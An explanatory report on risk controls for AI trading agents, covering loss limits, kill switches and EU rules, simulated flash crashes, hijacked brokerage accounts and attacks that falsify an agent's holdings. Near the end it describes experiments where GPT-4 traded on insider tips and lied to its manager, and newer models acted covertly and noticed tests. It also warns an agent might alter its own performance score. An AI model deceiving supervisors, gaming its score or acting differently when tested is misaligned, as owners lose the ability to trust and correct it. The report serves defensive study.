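The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, run by the lab Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* examines whether a language model with minimal guidance can trade systematically without training for the task. In the first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models started with $10,000 each and traded crypto for just over two weeks using the same prompts. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances.

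| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at 63 percent, and reports that the Grok, GPT and Gemini models tended to sell short more than the others.

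Two weeks is far too short to rank the models by skill, because a model would need a Sharpe ratio of about 10 to reach a test statistic of 2 in that time. The results do give some information about risk, since volatility takes much less time to measure than skill. About three months of daily results are enough to estimate it to within roughly a tenth. A model that loses more than 40 percent in two weeks is taking far more risk than most owners would accept, whatever its skill. A 10 percent drawdown rule would have stopped the four losing models much earlier and saved most of the $20,400 they lost. It might also have stopped the winner, if its balance fell 10 percent from a peak.

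Nof1 ran another season, 1.5, which ended in early December. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that it lasted two weeks and consisted of four competitions. The winner was a previously undisclosed version of Grok, which gained 12 percent on average and made money in all four. GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third. Grok's four profits are weaker evidence than they seem, because the competitions took place over the same short period and one favorable market could have helped in all of them. The change in the rankings is also hard to interpret, because newer models had replaced several of those from a month before. The first season's results would have given an owner little reason to choose Qwen.

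Most other evidence comes from *backtests*, which run a strategy on past prices. Xia and colleagues found that 48 of the 80 studies they examined reported a control for *survivorship bias*, the error of testing only on companies that still exist. If the developer of the example account's agent backtests it on today's 500 largest US companies, the list leaves out firms that collapsed and includes firms that were small then and have since grown huge, so buying almost any stock on it would have looked like a good decision.

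Only 47 of the 80 reported how simulated orders became trades. A backtest can look profitable because it lets an agent buy at the day's closing price after seeing it, which a real agent usually can't do.

Repeated testing can also mislead the owner, and the problem is worse with AI agents because they can write and test strategies so quickly. Suppose an agent tries 100 strategies, none with any real merit, on four years of past prices. The best of them will show a test statistic of about 2.5 on average, equivalent to a Sharpe ratio of 1.25. If the owner sees only that one, it looks like a genuine discovery. The owner should ask how many strategies the agent tried, and start the track record from the day the chosen strategy began trading live.

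### Sweeping out the profits

A successful agent's capital grows even if the owner never adds any. At 12 percent a year, $10 million compounds to about $96 million after 20 years. At today's ratio of positions to equity, the agent would then be managing about $145 million of positions. Few accounts earn 12 percent for that long, but even an agent with no power to withdraw can come to direct far more money if the owner leaves the gains in the account.

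The owner can keep the agent's capital from growing by capping the account at $10 million and regularly *sweeping* anything above that into another account. If the account earned 12 percent every year, the sweeps would remove $1.2 million a year. After 20 years, the agent would still be trading $10 million, and the owner would have received $24 million in profits.

If the owner earns 5 percent a year on the swept money elsewhere, the $24 million grows to about $40 million, and the total with the account is about $50 million. That is much less than $96 million, so a sweep is expensive if the agent can earn 12 percent on any amount. But the owner can always give some of the money back to the agent, and with the cap in place, the owner decides on each increase in the agent's capital.

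The owner should make the withdrawals, or have the custodian make them automatically to an account the owner named in advance. The program that calculates drawdowns has to adjust for these withdrawals. Otherwise, taking $600,000 of profit out of a $10.6 million account would look like a 5.7 percent loss and trigger the halving rule. The owner should not automatically refill an account that falls below $10 million, because an agent that loses steadily would keep receiving new capital.

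### Two Sigma and the power to change the model

All of these rules fail if the agent can alter the numbers they rely on. Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades on computer models, found that a researcher, Jian Wu, had apparently done this. In September 2025, after Wu had left the firm, prosecutors and the SEC brought parallel cases against him. The details below are allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when the authorities announced the cases.

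Wu built models that forecast the prices of shares and other assets. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that he secretly changed the models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns data into a forecast, after the firm had approved the models and released them for use. He also allegedly tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform.

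In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that a developer altered at least fourteen Two Sigma models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively copied the forecasts of the firm's other models, while he presented them as unique. Copying can distort how much a firm invests, because agreement between two models is a good reason to buy more of a share only if their predictions are independent. Otherwise the firm is counting the same evidence twice. The SEC alleges that the changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it hadn't intended, and cost some clients at least $165 million, which the firm repaid.

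Wu's pay depended on how good the models looked. Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* reports that he received $23 million for 2022, up from $2.8 million the year before. Prosecutors allege that when the firm discovered the scheme, he changed the parameters again to hide what he had done.

Wu denied responsibility in a court filing in December 2023, before the charges. He blamed the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's separate case against Two Sigma partly supports him on the controls. The SEC said that staff had warned about numerous employees having unrestricted access to a database holding some models' parameters, and that the firm took four years to fix the problem. According to the SEC, Two Sigma's two advisory companies agreed to pay $45 million each without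 admitting or denying its findings.

Wu allegedly controlled the information that the firm used to decide how much to invest and how much to pay him. He didn't need to withdraw any client money, and a check on order sizes could have passed every trade his changes caused. An AI agent could gain the same control if it can edit its own risk estimates, the file that records its past profits, or the data used to test it. Even without a salary as a motive, an agent instructed to improve its performance score might find changing the score easier than trading well.

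The capital limits, the approved version of the agent and the performance calculation therefore belong with the order limits, on a machine the agent cannot reach. The owner can also record a digital fingerprint of the approved files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and compare it every day with the fingerprint of the running version. A check like that on Two Sigma's parameters would have exposed an unapproved change within a day.

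Xia and colleagues describe trading agents designed to retain lessons between decisions. Some also rewrite their own strategy code or the procedures they use to update it. Preventing such an agent from changing would remove the feature that makes it attractive. The owner can let it rewrite its strategy in a test copy, have a person approve each new version before it trades real money, and restart its track record when the change is large. No version should control its own loss limits or capital.

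## Stopping the agent and closing its positions

When an agent breaches a loss rule, or the program starts rejecting one order after another, the owner has to stop the agent. Owners usually do this with a *kill switch*, which immediately cancels open orders and blocks new ones. It doesn't sell anything, so the account can keep losing money after the agent has stopped.

### Four separate acts

"Stopping the agent" can mean any of four things, and different parties can do each of them.

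| Act | What remains afterwards | Who can do it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block new orders | Open orders and positions | Owner's program, broker or exchange | Under a second for the program |
| Cancel open orders | Positions | Owner's program or broker, and sometimes the exchange | Usually seconds |
| Revoke the agent's access | Open orders and positions | Owner or broker | Seconds online, minutes by phone |
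| Close the positions | Cash | Owner or broker | Minutes to days, and only while the market is trading |

The program has to block the agent from trading before cancelling its orders, because an agent that can still trade may replace them within seconds. A cancellation can reach the exchange just after the order has executed, so the program should wait for the broker to confirm each cancellation, then compare the account's positions with the broker's records.

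It is better to cut the agent's connection to the limit-checking program first and revoke the program's trading key only after the account's orders and positions have been dealt with, because the program needs the key to cancel orders and close positions. A retail customer whose agent connects straight to the broker should disconnect the agent first, then log in and cancel any orders it left open.

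An exchange cannot close an owner's positions. It can pause trading in a share, but then neither the owner nor the agent can sell.

### The kill functionality in EU law

RTS 6, the EU standard that requires price collars and order caps, also requires a kill switch. Its formal text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, including orders from clients, on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, which lets it stop one faulty agent without cancelling everyone's orders.

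ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm with several trading systems to have several kill switches and procedures, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately. An owner with agents at two brokers could meet the same standard with one script that contacts both.

This kill functionality covers only unexecuted orders. Positions fall under a separate duty to plan for emergencies. A firm needs a policy on when to use the switch, and procedures for shutting an algorithm down without disrupting the market and for managing the orders and positions the algorithm leaves behind. Compliance staff must always be able to reach someone who can operate the switch. While the algorithm trades, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem. Knight's staff took 45 minutes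 to stop their router, and the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

Brokers that give clients direct access to a market must be able to stop a client's orders and suspend the client. A companion standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's open orders if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading access. According to the text published by Better Regulation, those who can ask for a suspension also include the member itself and the firm that clears its trades.

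The example account's owner is not on that list, because the exchange's member is the broker. The owner has to ask the broker, so it is worth keeping the broker's emergency phone number somewhere other than on the computer that runs the agent. Exchanges must also be able to cancel completed trades if their own systems malfunction, but that doesn't help an owner whose agent traded badly.

### Freezing or flattening the example account

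*Freezing* an account blocks new orders and cancels open ones but keeps the positions. *Flattening* it also closes every position.

Closing all of the example account's positions means trading $7.5 million on each side, or $15 million in all. If trading costs average 0.2 percent, the owner pays about $30,000. If the alarm was false, rebuilding the positions costs roughly another $30,000.

Freezing costs nothing directly but leaves the account exposed to price moves. With 30 positions moving independently, the account's value typically swings by about $50,000 a day. Swings grow with the square root of time, so they are about $20,000 over one hour of trading and $60,000 over a day and a half. Unlike a commission, a swing is as likely to be a gain as a loss, but an owner who no longer trusts the agent has little reason to carry the risk for long. A reasonable rule is to freeze at once, look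 for the cause, and flatten if nobody has explained the fault by the end of the next trading day.

That reasoning depends on the long and short sides being balanced. A freeze can happen after the agent has bought some shares but before it has sold short the matching ones. With the net exposure limit of $1 million, a 3 percent move against the account would then cost up to $30,000. Selling the extra $1 million costs about $2,000, so the program should trim the larger side right after a freeze and leave the remaining positions for a person to consider.

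In some cases the owner should close positions sooner. If the fault itself created the positions, as at Knight, the owner should close those and keep the others. If the account is near its margin limit, the owner should reduce both long and short positions before the broker chooses what to sell. At a 10 percent drawdown, the owner has already decided to withdraw the capital, so all positions should be closed.

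Closing one side of the portfolio before the other can cost far more than the closing trades themselves. If the program sells the whole long side first, the account is left with an unhedged $7.5 million short position. A 3 percent rise in the market would then lose $225,000, which is more than the $200,000 daily loss limit and more than seven times the cost of closing both sides. Buying back the short side first creates the same problem if the market falls.

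The program should instead close positions in pairs, selling $200,000 of long shares while buying back $200,000 of short ones. The two sides then never differ by much more than $200,000, so a 3 percent move costs about $6,000. Closing everything takes 75 orders, or seven and a half minutes at 10 orders a minute.

The owner's other limits can interrupt the close, though. The $5 million daily trading cap would stop it after 25 orders. An account that sold its long side first would be left with $2.5 million long and $7.5 million short, and would lose $150,000 if prices rose 3 percent. One that closed in pairs would have about $5 million on each side. The owner should exempt the closing program, but not the agent, from the daily cap. If an exchange pauses trading in one company, the program should also keep an equal amount open on the other side until trading resumes.

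The 0.2 percent figure assumes a calm market, but the owner is most tempted to flatten in a panic, when flattening is most expensive. If the long shares then sell for 5 percent less than they are worth, closing the long side alone costs $375,000.

### What published trading agents do in a crash

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026), who also scored the options systems, assessed 15 published designs for trading agents built on language models. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without going through the model. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, relies on a risk team of language models that debate each trade. Its fastest configuration took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

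Seven of the designs have released code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code contains neither.

These findings cover published designs, not products that people use to trade. None of the seven releases can place an order by itself, so whoever connects one to a broker could add a halt function at the same time. Anyone who copies a design as published will not have that function.

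To estimate what this could cost, the researchers first measured how three models trade. They gave versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini a position of 300 shares and a series of market snapshots, some of which included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and GPT sold in 77 percent of cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

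The models also judged real hoaxes poorly. All three sold every time on the fake press release that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Gemini usually held its shares when shown the false tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press's account in 2013, and many of its replies named the hack. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President" in the same tweet, Gemini sold 96 percent of the time. It had apparently recognized a famous hoax from its training data, which won't help against a new one. GPT nearly always held on that tweet, usually citing a lack of confirmation.

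### One fake headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Other traders buy when the price falls below $100 and sell when it rises above. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, buying or selling with the probabilities the researchers had measured. Ten minutes into the hour, the fake SEC report appears in the agents' news feeds. The researchers counted a fall of at least 5 percent as a flash crash and ran each setting 50 times.

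With 100 agents following DeepSeek's behavior, the headline caused a crash in 2 percent of runs. With 200, it caused one in 92 percent of runs. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models they followed, and the price fell by nearly 10 percent on average.

Most of the damage came from how quickly the agents sold. The 400 agents together held 120,000 shares, worth $12 million. When a single seller sold that many shares over ten minutes in a market without agents, the price fell by only 2.6 percent. The agents sold almost as many within four minutes, faster than the other traders could buy them.

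The researchers also tested the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks, called *Limit Up-Limit Down*. In the simulation, the price cannot move more than 5 percent from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs because the sales were spread over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

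Two controls outside the model worked much better. An automatic freeze blocks the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute, and a loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent. The table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 agents that behave like DeepSeek, for the headline and for a larger crash that starts elsewhere in the market.

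| Setting | Fake headline | Crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents with the US trading pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agents with the loss limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with the automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents with both freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The loss limit alone did not stop the agents from selling in response to the headline, because they sold before any of them had lost 3 percent. With both controls, the agents no longer caused or deepened a crash.

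The result depends on whether an agent that reaches its limit is halted or has its position sold. With a conventional stop-loss, which sells the position after a 3 percent loss, the price collapsed by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own thresholds.

This is a good reason to tighten two rules in the example account. After a $200,000 loss, the daily loss limit still lets the agent reduce its positions, which is how the agents in the simulation did their damage. The owner could block the agent completely at that point and leave any closing to the program. The 5 percent drawdown rule also requires selling, since it halves the agent's capital. The owner should freeze the account when it reaches the threshold, then make the cut in pairs over several hours. Selling immediately would put the account's orders in the same few minutes as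 those of other accounts with the same rule.

### How far the simulation carries over

The simulated share trades thinly compared with the large companies in the example account. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run. That is about 1 percent of the agentic accounts Robinhood reported in September, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and trade on the same model's decisions.

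The agents also share a four-minute cycle, which makes their sales bunch together. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs, but 600 still did in 97 percent. Real agents don't share a clock, so 13 percent is probably the more realistic result for 400 agents.

The market's design also favors freezing, because the share is always worth $100 and the other traders always bring the price back. Since a freeze could trap an investor in a failing company, the researchers also tested what happens when the share's true value falls by 8 percent. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their investors did 4 to 6 percentage points worse than if they had held. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1 percent of its new value. This resolves the concern for a single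 piece of bad news, but not for a company whose shares fall for weeks, because the simulation lasts one hour.

The simulated agents are much simpler than the 15 designs, since each follows one short prompt and holds one share. In most runs, they act on recorded probabilities instead of consulting a model. The researchers checked this shortcut by letting GPT make about 10,000 decisions live as the price moved, and the market crashed as often as before. The study is therefore convincing about how a crash could happen, but it can't show how likely one is in a real market.

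### The Bank of England on market-wide switches

If the exchanges' existing pauses can miss a crash like this, regulators might want their own way to stop trading. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised this possibility in *Agents of change*, a speech published on 30 June. The Bank is running experiments with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of AI agents make them herd. She said this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

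Breeden raised this as a question for research. She did not propose a switch, say who would operate one or set a date for deciding. She said trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she expected this could change quickly.

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that members of Parliament's Treasury Committee had already accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the charge in a letter the committee published in April, and pointed to its simulations and its work on how agents might affect trading.

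A market-wide switch would stop the agents that caused the trouble, but it would also stop people from closing risky positions, and the regulator would have to recognize a meltdown within minutes. In the simulated crash that started elsewhere, the exchanges' pause stopped trading about twice per run and helped somewhat. But the freeze inside each agent's own trading system worked better and left everyone else free to trade.

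Breeden also doubted that people could realistically oversee everything an agent does. But people can still approve rare decisions. In the example account, someone might need to approve a restart or a flattening only a few times a year.

### False alarms and who holds the switch

An automatic trigger will sometimes fire for no good reason. In the simulation, with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, the freeze fired 0.6 times per calm hour, or about four times per trading day. With agents that behaved like Gemini, which trades more, it fired about 16 times a day. A less sensitive threshold cut these rates to about one and ten times a day, and the agents still added at most 1.5 percentage points to any fall.

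If an agent holds shares for days, freezing its account for ten minutes on a false alarm costs almost nothing. Flattening the example account on a false alarm costs about $60,000, including the cost of rebuilding the positions. Ten such mistakes a year would cost $600,000, three quarters of the $800,000 that a good agent might be expected to earn above cash. The owner should therefore let software freeze the account on its own but have a person decide whether to flatten it.

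Anyone the owner trusts should be able to freeze the agent easily, including at least one person who will be awake when the owner isn't, with the broker's trading desk as a backup. The agent can also have the power to freeze itself, since an attacker could at worst use it to interrupt trading. Restarting should take more authority. RTS 6 requires the independent risk team to be outside the trader's chain of command, and the same idea applies to an outside developer that earns fees when the agent trades. The developer can help explain a fault but shouldn't decide alone that the agent is safe to run again.

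The power to close all positions needs the most protection, because someone who could trigger $15 million of forced trades could place their own orders just ahead of them. The profit would be small in shares of large US companies, but it would grow with the size of the account and in thinly traded companies. An owner with more at stake could require two people to approve the closure.

The switch also has to work when other things have failed. If the owner's program crashes, it can't cancel the orders it has already sent, and they stay in the market. Some brokers automatically cancel a customer's open orders when the connection drops, and the owner should ask for this where it exists. The owner should also be able to freeze the account through the broker's website, with a login that the agent's computer has never stored.

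### Testing the switch

EU firms must test their emergency plans every year. They must also check that their trading systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. The second test is useful because firms are most likely to need a kill switch when trading is heavy, which is when Knight's monitoring tool fell behind.

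The owner of the example account can run a smaller drill every month. The agent places a few orders at prices too far from the market to execute, and the owner freezes the account. The owner then checks with the broker that no orders remain open and that the agent's next order fails. Repeating the drill with the program switched off shows whether the broker's website or phone line works as a backup. A practice run that closes $200,000 on each side costs about $800.

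One test should use bad data, such as a failed price feed that reports every share as worth zero. The account's long shares would appear to have lost all their value, and a program that closes positions automatically might sell them all. Missing or impossible prices should trigger a trading freeze and a call to the owner, and the program should not close any position until it has prices from a second source.

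## Checking for the harm that trading rights alone allow

A kill switch helps once somebody has noticed a problem. Some harms are hard to notice because every order is within its limits, every trade settles against payment and the custodian's statement is accurate. An agent, or a thief with its key, can give money away by trading at bad prices. An agent can also break the law in a way that makes money for the owner, which no loss limit will detect.

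| Harm | Main check | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying too high or selling too low | Compare each trade with an independent price | Owner's program |
| A thief trading with a stolen login or key | Restrict where the key works and what it can buy | Broker or exchange |
| An agent acting on wrong information about its holdings | Read holdings from the broker's records | Owner's program |
| Trading on inside information | Control what the agent reads, and block orders in certain companies | Firm that runs the agent |
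| Manipulating a share price | Look for suspicious patterns in orders and trades | Broker, exchange and regulator |
| Agents that learn not to compete | Compare trading across firms | Exchange and regulator |

### Japan's hijacked brokerage accounts

In 2025, criminals used stolen passwords to trade in thousands of Japanese brokerage accounts. *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected* explains that people had considered such accounts safe because a thief who sold the shares would still have needed a bank account in the victim's name to withdraw the proceeds. Instead of withdrawing money, the criminals sold the victims' investments and bought thinly traded shares, which pushed up the prices. They apparently then sold their own holdings of those shares at the higher prices.

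The Financial Services Agency's *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026), a monthly table from Japan's financial regulator, counts 10,598 cases of unauthorized trading from January 2025 to June 2026. Of these, 747 were in 2026. Over the whole period, account hijackers sold about ¥436 billion of securities (roughly $3 billion) and bought about ¥384 billion. These are amounts traded, not losses, because the victims still owned the securities the hijackers bought. Some press totals add the sales to the purchases, which counts much of the same money twice.

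Wagatsuma, Horiuchi and Nakamichi, in *Hackers use Japanese brokerage a/cs in $700 mn global stock manipulation*, describe a customer who lost ¥639,777, about 12 percent of her holdings, when hijackers used her retirement account to buy Chinese shares. Another customer said he lost around ¥50 million (about $350,000). He had only ever bought funds that track the S&P 500, but the hijackers used his account to buy individual shares with borrowed money. He called his broker as soon as he got a notification on his phone, but the broker said it could not freeze the account and later told him it would sell his index funds to cover the losses.

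Three controls from earlier sections would have helped him, and none depends on keeping the password secret. A list of permitted instruments would have blocked the trades in individual shares, a cash account would have prevented the borrowing, and a working freeze would have limited the damage once he called.

In December 2025, Japan's Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission filed a criminal charge against a company and its director. Its *Filing of a Criminal Charge Regarding Market Manipulation Case Involving Unauthorized Access* (2025) alleges that they and others used hijacked accounts to raise the price of one company's shares on 17 March, then sold 722,900 shares at the inflated price that day. The exchange's regulatory arm helped with the case. Exchanges and regulators can compare trading across accounts, which a single owner cannot do. On one day in April, trading in a company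 that the second customer named reached 5.8 million shares, 30 times its usual volume.

At first, many victims got nothing back. According to Japan Today's *Victims of securities account hijacking to be compensated*, brokers' terms often excluded liability for any trade made with the correct ID and password. Ten large firms then agreed to compensate customers anyway, in amounts that depend partly on how the customer managed the password and what precautions the broker took. The industry association called this an exceptional measure. The US banks whose new terms treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own rely on much the same exclusion as the Japanese brokers.

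Unauthorized trading fell from 3,027 cases in April 2025 to 116 in December, after brokers warned customers and added login checks. Monthly cases then stayed between 101 and 171 in the first half of 2026. The Financial Services Agency (2026) told brokers to require, by the end of June 2026, login methods that resist phishing (fake sites and messages that trick people into giving up passwords). Stronger logins protect the owner's access but do little to protect the agent's, because a program that holds a valid key doesn't log in the way a person does.

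### Stolen trading keys

Thieves have also drained crypto exchange accounts using API keys that could not withdraw funds, according to CyberNews research reported in TechRadar's *Cybercriminals have abused API keys to steal millions in crypto*. A thief who can trade in the victim's account can make it buy at an inflated price from an account the thief controls.

The largest known leak of such keys came from 3Commas, a service whose customers connect trading bots to their exchange accounts. In December 2022, somebody published about 100,000 keys, according to SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022). A group of traders had already reported losing about $22 million. Some of those keys may have allowed more than trading, but bad trades seem to explain at least some of the losses. FXStreet (2022) quoted a report that thieves had taken FTX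 customers' funds by trading against them.

3Commas said in its *Notice on API data disclosure incident* that attacks on customers' exchange accounts had begun in October. It first blamed phishing, and asked exchanges to revoke every connected key only after the leak at the end of December. Its customers therefore depended on 3Commas to discover the theft and on the exchanges to act on it. Keys that expired every 30 days would have stopped working at least once during those months, though replacements stored in the same place could have leaked too.

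Many exchanges let the owner tie a key to particular internet addresses, so it works only from the computer that runs the agent or the owner's limit-checking program. This makes a copied key much less useful, but it doesn't help if the thief controls that computer. *5 Forex Firms Report Customer Damage after GMO Server Breach* reports that in October 2026, five Japanese currency brokers disclosed harm to customers after intruders reached servers leased from GMO Internet and took the trading logins stored there. The brokers blocked fraudulent orders and suspended some trading for affected customers. Boston 25 News' *Japanese online service company GMO apologizes for security breaches and promises compensation* reports that GMO's chief executive admitted the company had received internal warnings about the weakness and failed to act properly.

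An owner who rents a server for an agent takes the same risk. This is another reason to keep the trading key with the limit-checking program instead of on the agent's machine, so that a thief who takes over that machine can trade only within the owner's limits.

### How much can leak from the example account

Those limits put a ceiling on how much value can leave the account through bad prices:

largest daily leak ≈ price collar × daily value traded

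The example account's limits so far, a 3 percent collar and $5 million of trades a day, allow a loss of at most $150,000 a day. If the agent needs to trade $10 million a day, the owner could tighten the collar to 2 percent, which makes the maximum daily loss $200,000. The agent could lose that much in five minutes by sending 50 orders of $200,000, each losing $4,000.

At $200,000 a day, the account would reach the 5 percent drawdown on the third day. The program would then freeze it, and the owner should look for the cause before restarting. If the owner missed the leak, halved the agent's capital and trading cap, and restarted, the account would leak another $100,000 a day. After five more days, or about eight trading days in all, the total would be near $1 million, the point at which the owner withdraws the rest. Market gains or losses on the account's positions would shift these figures.

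In practice, the leak from large US shares should be much smaller. An agent that offers to pay 2 percent too much on an exchange will usually trade with whoever is offering the best price, so an accomplice can't count on being the seller. Thinly traded shares have fewer sellers, and the collar is less reliable for them because the reference price may be wrong. A collar based on the latest price also rises when someone pushes the price up, and ten rises of 2 percent compound to about 22 percent. To limit this, the program can add a second collar based on the previous day's closing price.

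The ceiling doesn't apply to options, where one order can lose many times its price. Wang and Saxena add that a single options contract may trade so little that an agent's order is the only visible one. Someone who has watched the agent's habits could then anticipate the order and trade against it at a favorable price.

A drawdown limit can also miss small, steady losses. Suppose the agent loses 0.03 percent on each trade beyond normal costs, or $3,000 a day on $10 million of daily trades. Over 250 trading days, that is $750,000. If the agent would otherwise have earned $800,000, the account still finishes the year up $50,000, and the daily loss and drawdown rules may never trigger. The owner might blame the strategy for the disappointing year.

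The owner can check for this with *transaction cost analysis*, which compares the price of each trade with the market price when the agent sent the order. This takes much less time than judging skill. If a share's price swings by 30 percent a year, it typically moves by about 0.1 percent in a minute, so an order that fills within a minute will miss its starting price by about that much by chance. Over 1,000 orders, about a month of trading at this pace, these chance errors average out to roughly 0.003 percent if they are independent, so an extra cost of 0.03 percent, ten times as large, would stand out from chance. The owner still needs a fair estimate of normal costs, perhaps from another broker, because a high figure can also mean that the agent's orders are too large or too hurried.

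All of these figures depend on someone other than the agent valuing the positions. If the agent paid $500,000 for a private loan worth $300,000 and recorded it at cost, the account would show no loss and the drawdown rule would not be triggered. Shares of large US companies have public closing prices, so the custodian can value them easily, but someone has to estimate the value of loans and complex contracts.

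Infinity Q, a New York investment firm, used an outside pricing service for such contracts. Its founder, James Velissaris, secretly changed the inputs and inflated the value of the firm's funds by more than $1 billion, according to the SEC's 2022 complaint. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud that year. An outside valuation is independent only if the manager can't choose its inputs.

### When the agent is wrong about its own holdings

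An agent's trades depend partly on what it believes it already owns. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, tested what happens when that belief is false. They ran two kinds of agent on a month of past prices for about 100 large US-listed companies, starting with $5,000. An *adaptive* agent chose its own tools and steps, while a *procedural* agent followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. The researchers changed the holdings each agent saw but not the true record of its trades.

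The procedural agent made 0.91 percent with correct information. In the altered run, it always saw that it still held some of a stock, however much it had already sold. It kept selling, and because the test allowed short selling, it built up a large short position while the market rose and lost 61 percent. Its positions averaged about six and a half times its capital.

The adaptive agent had the opposite problem. It always saw a holding of zero, so it kept buying the same share. Its return rose from 7.81 to 9.83 percent because that share went up, while the average size of its largest position grew from 26 to 44 percent of the account. An owner who looked only at profit would have thought the agent had improved.

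In another test, the researchers fed an agent false prices. It sold everything one day, and the next day it made decisions as if it still held nine Apple shares. Nobody had altered its record of holdings, so this mistake could happen without an attacker.

The loss of 61 percent comes from one backtest with no trading costs, and the attack requires access to the software that reports the agent's holdings. Smaller differences in the paper mean little. The procedural agent made 5.83 percent in the fake-news test and 0.91 percent in a run without an attack, which suggests that results can vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the attack. The 61 percent loss is far outside that range, and the trades make its cause easy to trace.

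The example account's cap on gross exposure, 1.5 times equity, would have stopped this early by rejecting most of the short sales. But that depends on the program using the right data. If it had used the agent's record of its holdings, which showed a small, steady position, it would have accepted every order. The program has to get holdings, cash and unfilled orders directly from the broker, over a connection that the agent cannot reach.

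The program can also catch the error on the first wrong order. US rules require brokers to mark each sale of shares as long (the seller owns them) or short. The owner can require the agent to label its sales the same way and have the program check each label against the broker's record. If the agent labels a sale of 200 shares as long and the broker's record shows none, the program rejects the order and alerts the owner.

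Few systems check their inputs this way. None of the 26 options-trading systems that Wang and Saxena scored compares its market data with a second source, and 17 of them can place trades with no required human step.

### Trading on inside information

Insider trading means trading on important information that isn't public, in breach of a duty to keep it confidential or not to use it. An order based on a tip can look the same as any other order and pass every limit on size and price.

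Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, ran the best-known experiment on this. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. The model's manager had told it that the company didn't approve of insider trading. The model then received messages about the firm's poor results, failed to find a good trade, and got a tip from a colleague about an unannounced merger.

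GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs. When it did, it hid the real reason from its manager about nine times in ten, and it usually repeated the lie when the manager asked directly. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The researchers designed the situation to put the model under pressure, so the rates don't estimate how often an agent would do this at work. The runs did show that a model could break a rule it had just read and conceal this from its supervisor.

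GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later tests have given mixed results. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024), nine models each played the head of a financial firm that could use customers' money to pay its debts. The models differed widely in how likely they were to do so, and each model's likelihood changed with the expected profit and the regulation it faced. An owner therefore can't assume that one model's result applies to another, or to the same model in a different situation.

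Apollo and OpenAI tested newer models in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They measured covert actions, such as withholding information a user would want, across 26 settings. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13 percent of cases before anti-scheming training and 0.4 percent afterwards. The trained models also remarked more often that they might be in a test, which accounted for some of the drop. A model that behaves well in a compliance test may therefore behave worse with a real account.

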